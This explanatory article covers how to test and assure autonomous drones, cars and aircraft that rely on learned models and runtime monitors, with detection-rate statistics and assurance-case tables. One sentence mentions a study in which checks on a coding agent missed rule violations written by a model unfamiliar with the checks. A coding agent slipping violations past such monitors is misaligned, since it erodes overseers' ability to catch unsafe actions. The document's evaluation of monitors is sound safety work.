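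According to the slides, the POMDP updates less often than the model of the drone's motion, which updates every 0.01 seconds, and the team had to find a suitable interval by experiment. This interval limits how quickly the drone can respond. If the POMDP updated every half second and needed two odd readings to recognise an unlisted condition, recognition could take a full second, during which a drone flying at 10 metres per second would travel 10 metres.

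Madni and colleagues suggest using the belief to explain the drone's decisions. For example, the belief in failure falls as the drone takes actions to avoid it. This helps with debugging, but it is not evidence that the belief is right. Those actions make failure less likely under the model's transition probabilities, so the belief would tend to fall even if the actions had no real effect.

Neither the slides nor the 2018 report's account of the drone's states, observations and actions gives a detection rate for unplanned states. A November 2018 poster by Madni and colleagues lists collecting data on more complex scenarios as future work.

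The expandable POMDP that Pouya and Madni applied to autonomous vehicles is the version most clearly designed for conditions outside its listed states. In one simulation of such a model, a car drove on a multilane motorway, and a random function occasionally produced a signal that no listed state could explain. When this happened, the model added a hidden state, and the car held its speed until the model's belief returned to the listed states. The model's decisions broadly matched those of a time-to-collision rule that had full information, and the model switched decisions less often.

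This test shows that the mechanism runs, but not how well it detects real novelties. The signals were designed to be new, so the model could hardly fail to detect them. They also apparently had no connection to danger in the simulated traffic, so no response to them could be right or wrong. A fair test would count collisions, because a car that changes its decisions less often may be better or may just be responding too slowly.

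The work at General Motors also did not include a test of the whole system. *An MBSE Approach for Development of Resilient Automated Automotive Systems* reports that adding random noise to a simulated car's position barely changed its average distance from the lane's centre, but this tested only the function that scores steering choices.

### Missed and false alarms in related systems

Tests of related systems provide some of the missing kinds of figures. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020), produced under the same DARPA programme as the Collins demonstration, combines a learned probabilistic model with a fixed requirement that a taxiing aircraft stay within two metres of the runway's centre line.

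A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The probabilistic model combines this estimate with the aircraft's previous position, a second classifier's output for the image and the output of a detector for unusual images. It then assigns a probability to each of nine intervals across the runway, seven of which lie within two metres of the centre line. The total probability of those seven is the "assurance measure", which the model can also forecast for the next two seconds. If the probability that the aircraft is outside the two-metre limit reaches 30 per cent, the model reports that the requirement to stay within it is no longer met. A separate part of the system can then slow or stop the aircraft.

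Asaadi and colleagues compared this model with the network's own estimate in a flight simulator, under lighting and weather that were not in the training data for either. They count an aircraft within the limit as a "positive", so their "specificity" is the share of excursions detected. The table restates these results as missed excursions and false alarms.

| Network's training | Test | Missed, network alone | Missed, with model | False alarms, network alone | False alarms, with model |
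|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 | 5% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 | 13% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 | 15% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 | 80% | 20% | 0% | 2% |

The most striking result came from the overcast noon test, where the network alone missed almost every excursion and the probabilistic model caught almost all of them. However, the probabilistic model also raised false alarms in 20 per cent of the cases where the aircraft was safely within the limit. At that rate, an aircraft that checks its position several times a second would probably stop often.

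The perfect scores are harder to interpret because Asaadi and colleagues don't give the number of excursions in each test. A monitor that caught all of 30 excursions could still have a true miss rate of nearly 10 per cent. The comparison shows only that the model improves on the network it monitors. A tougher comparison would be with a position check that uses neither the model nor the network, such as the GPS monitor on the Collins aircraft.

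Another problem is that the requirement can count as met when the model has no information about the aircraft's position. The model returns a uniform belief when its inputs are unlike its training data, which Asaadi and colleagues count as an advantage. If that belief is uniform over the nine intervals, the two outside the limit have a combined probability of 2/9, or 22 per cent, which is below the 30 per cent threshold. If the belief is instead uniform over the width of a 30-metre runway, 26 metres lie outside the limit, so the probability of being outside is 87 per cent. The designers could avoid depending on this choice by treating an unusual image as a reason to slow down, whatever the probability.

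Fixed rules can also catch many failures of a learned component. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes FAME, a framework that turns a written safety requirement into a monitor for silent failures, in which a network gives a confident wrong answer and no component reports an error. FAME has no learned model of hidden states, so it is closer to the "simple" side of the comparison.

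Yang and Wang tested the monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90 per cent of camera frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs, and the monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5 per cent. In one case, low sun blinded the camera and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor had been tracking the pedestrian and raised the alarm.

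With only 31 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is about 79 to 99 per cent. The monitor raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, and Yang and Wang calculate an interval of 0 to 3.6 per cent for the false-alarm rate in those runs. They don't report false alarms for the 69 difficult runs in which the detector met the requirement, which are probably the runs where a false alarm was most likely.

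The two misses occurred because the fixed rule applies only to objects that the network has classified as pedestrians. In both cases, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule was vacuously true. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. But a car on the road can't check this rule, because it doesn't know which objects are really pedestrians. It would need other evidence, such as a second sensor that detects movement.

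### Is the estimated risk right?

*ReSonAte* (2021) describes a system that estimates a car's collision rate as it drives. It starts from a bow-tie diagram, in which threats lead to a loss of control and then to harm, with barriers in between that may stop the sequence. For a threat with two barriers that work with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the collision rate is

$$f_{\text{collision}} = f_{\text{threat}}\,(1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

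If a slow vehicle appears in the lane once a minute, the main controller might prevent a collision 90 per cent of the time and emergency braking might prevent one in 80 per cent of the remaining cases. The estimated rate is then 0.02 collisions a minute. Engineers draw the diagram in advance, but they use simulated runs to estimate how likely each of these two barriers is to work, and the probabilities change with the conditions. For example, rain makes emergency braking less reliable, and a blurred camera image makes the main controller less reliable.

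ReSonAte's developers compared its estimates with the actual number of collisions in 608 simulated runs. Their baseline was a constant rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average over the same runs. Because this baseline is always right on average, a model can beat it only by telling dangerous runs from safe ones. ReSonAte fit the data better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7 for the constant rate.

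A difference of 30.9 means that ReSonAte assigned the full set of results about 26 trillion times as much probability, but spread over 608 runs, the advantage is only about 5 per cent per run. The estimates clearly contain information about risk, but a single estimate is of fairly little use in predicting whether the car will collide in the next minute. Estimates above one collision a minute were too high, though this may not matter much in practice, since a car with that collision rate should stop anyway.

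The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthened each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, so a test that timed only the calculation would miss nearly all of the delay. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers almost two metres in the added time.

The developers could check calibration because their prototype crashed often. It averaged 0.829 collisions a minute, which gives a 56 per cent chance of at least one in any given minute. They acknowledge that in a refined product, collisions would come from rare combinations of conditions that random sampling seldom produces. The diagram also includes only two threats, pedestrians and other vehicles, so a fallen tree would not raise the estimated threat rate, though a strange camera image might lower the estimated reliability of the main controller.

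### Novelties that the testers chose

To measure whether a monitor detects unlisted conditions, testers have to create some, and they can only create conditions they have thought of. The test conditions therefore tend to resemble those the monitor was built to detect. ReSonAte's occlusion detector, for example, flags images in which connected black pixels cover more than 15 per cent of the area, and the developers tested the system by blacking out 15 to 30 per cent of the image. A smear of mud that blurred half the lens without blackening it would be a harder case.

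Testers can reduce this problem by dividing the work between two teams. One team builds the monitor and freezes it. The other, which hasn't seen the design, chooses classes of fault and keeps them secret until the test. This separation can matter a lot. Zabolotnii's improved checks on a coding agent missed violations only in the cases written by a model that hadn't seen the checks.

The second team should count classes of fault as well as runs. Suppose it simulates each of ten classes 100 times, and the monitor always detects nine of them and never detects the tenth. The detection rate of 90 per cent over 1,000 runs is less precise than it looks, because the team has sampled only ten kinds of novelty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for 9 out of 10 is about 56 to 99.7 per cent.

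Even this interval depends on the second team's ideas being a random sample of the conditions the drone will meet, and they aren't, because people in the same field tend to imagine the same faults. Records of real surprises may provide better test cases. Engineers could train a model only on data from before a certain date and test it on conditions that first appeared afterwards, like the intermittent encoder failure that Smyth and Mellstrom's antenna monitor detected. Each class of condition can test the response to novelty only once, because the builders will add it to the model or adjust the monitor after seeing the result.

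Any monitor that relies on a neural network is also likely to miss some novelties. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If every vehicle in the training images has wheels, the network need not represent them, and the monitor may not flag a vehicle without wheels. More varied training data help, but nobody can guarantee that the data vary in every way that a future novelty might. A successful test on ten fault classes shows only that the network represents the features that distinguish those ten.

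### Hours without a failure

Testers can avoid choosing novelties by operating the system normally and counting failures of any kind. As with Kaplan and Garrick's unlisted scenarios, the probability of no failures in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$, if they occur independently at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence:

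$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{\ln 20}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

After 3,000 hours without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.001 per hour. A system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of running that long without failing. This is different from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 0.001, which would also depend on how plausible each rate was before the test. A single failure in the 3,000 hours would raise the bound to about 0.0016 per hour.

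The bound falls so slowly that showing a rate below one failure per billion hours would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand drones flying day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, conclude that assurance at such levels requires both testing and a nearly complete understanding of how the system works. They consider that understanding infeasible at present for machine learning, because training produces behaviour that engineers can't trace through the network.

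The calculation also requires that conditions stay the same. Suppose 1 per cent of the 3,000 hours were in fog. The drone then has only 30 failure-free hours in fog, so the bound for fog rises to 0.1 per hour. If the operator moves the same drone to a foggy coast, the figure of 0.001 no longer applies. The bound is infinite for any condition that never occurred during the test. Flying the same route 3,000 times in the same weather would also give a misleading total, because the hours wouldn't be independent samples of the conditions in service.

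This bound, like the limit on needless braking, includes failures from unlisted conditions, so it is a useful check on the other measures. But it can support only modest claims about rates.

### Retraining after the test

A model that learns in use is no longer the model that testers assessed. If the drone's model updates after every 100 hours, the 3,000 hours without a failure cover 30 versions for 100 hours each. The bound of 0.001 failures per hour applies to the average across those versions, but the bound for the latest version alone is 0.03. The earlier hours count towards the latest version only if engineers can show that the updates didn't make it worse.

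Engineers can get some evidence by replaying old recordings. If the old and new versions choose different actions at 40 out of a million recorded steps, engineers can examine all 40. A recording can't show how the flight would have continued after a different action, so some of the 40 need a simulation or another flight. Replay also doesn't test conditions that are missing from the recordings.

Adding a state also complicates the measures. Once engineers list a condition that used to raise the belief in the catch-all state, it no longer counts as unlisted. If the monitor detected that condition easily, the detection rate for the remaining unlisted conditions may fall even though the system has improved. Testers therefore need to run both versions on the same cases and count the same conditions as novelties.

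Asaadi and colleagues warn that online learning can invalidate an accepted safety argument. They recommend changing such arguments at fixed points between missions, while allowing numerical measures to update during a mission. This fits the practice of freezing the model for each flight and retraining it on the ground, because each version that flies then has its own test results.

### Recording the limits in an assurance case

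Engineers set out this evidence in a document called an assurance case. Bloomfield and Rushby describe it as the evidence and arguments that justify confidence in claims about a system, such as a claim that a certain failure will happen no more than once in a million uses. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for each such claim.

For a system with a learned model, each claim also needs a note of the conditions under which the evidence stops applying. For the drone, part of the case might look like this, with the invented figures from above:

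| Claim | Evidence | Limit | Reopen the claim if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about listed states are calibrated | Flights with known states | Same sensors and climate | A sensor changes or errors grow |
| The monitor notices most unlisted conditions | 9 of 10 fault classes from a separate team | Interval from 56 to 99.7 per cent, for faults that team could imagine | The monitor misses a condition in service |
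| Fewer than one loss per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours without a loss | This version and this mix of conditions | Engineers retrain the model or the operator moves the drone |
| The fallback lands the drone without the learned model | Proof and landing tests | Working motors and level ground | The drone flies over other terrain |

Software can check some of these conditions during operation. In ReSonAte, a claim that the remaining risk is tolerable becomes invalid when the estimated risk passes a threshold, and the car then stops. This check misses dangers that don't raise the estimate. The software bug shared by two computers, for example, would leave the estimated risk low and the claim apparently valid, so people also need to be able to reopen a claim after an accident or a near miss.

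The assurance case should also account for errors in the checks themselves. The National Academies give the example of a car designed to drive only in good weather. The car needs a detector to confirm that the weather is good, and a detector that relies on machine learning will sometimes be wrong. A safety claim limited to good weather therefore depends on how reliably the car recognises bad weather.

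The more the safety argument depends on the learned model, the more testing the model needs. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to depend on it as little as possible, as in the Simplex architecture, though they accept that some of the components guarding it will need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Suppose the drone meets a dangerous unlisted condition once in 100 hours, and the operator has to show fewer than one loss per 1,000 hours. If the fallback handles 95 per cent of these conditions by itself, the loss rate is 0.0005 per hour, which meets the target without the learned model. If the fallback handles only 80 per cent, the loss rate is 0.002 per hour, and the learned model has to catch more than half of the rest.

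The test with ten fault classes could only just support that, since the lower end of its interval is 56 per cent. But the fallback would have to miss those ten classes. If the learned model and the fallback detect the same faults, a high detection rate for the model adds nothing to the case.
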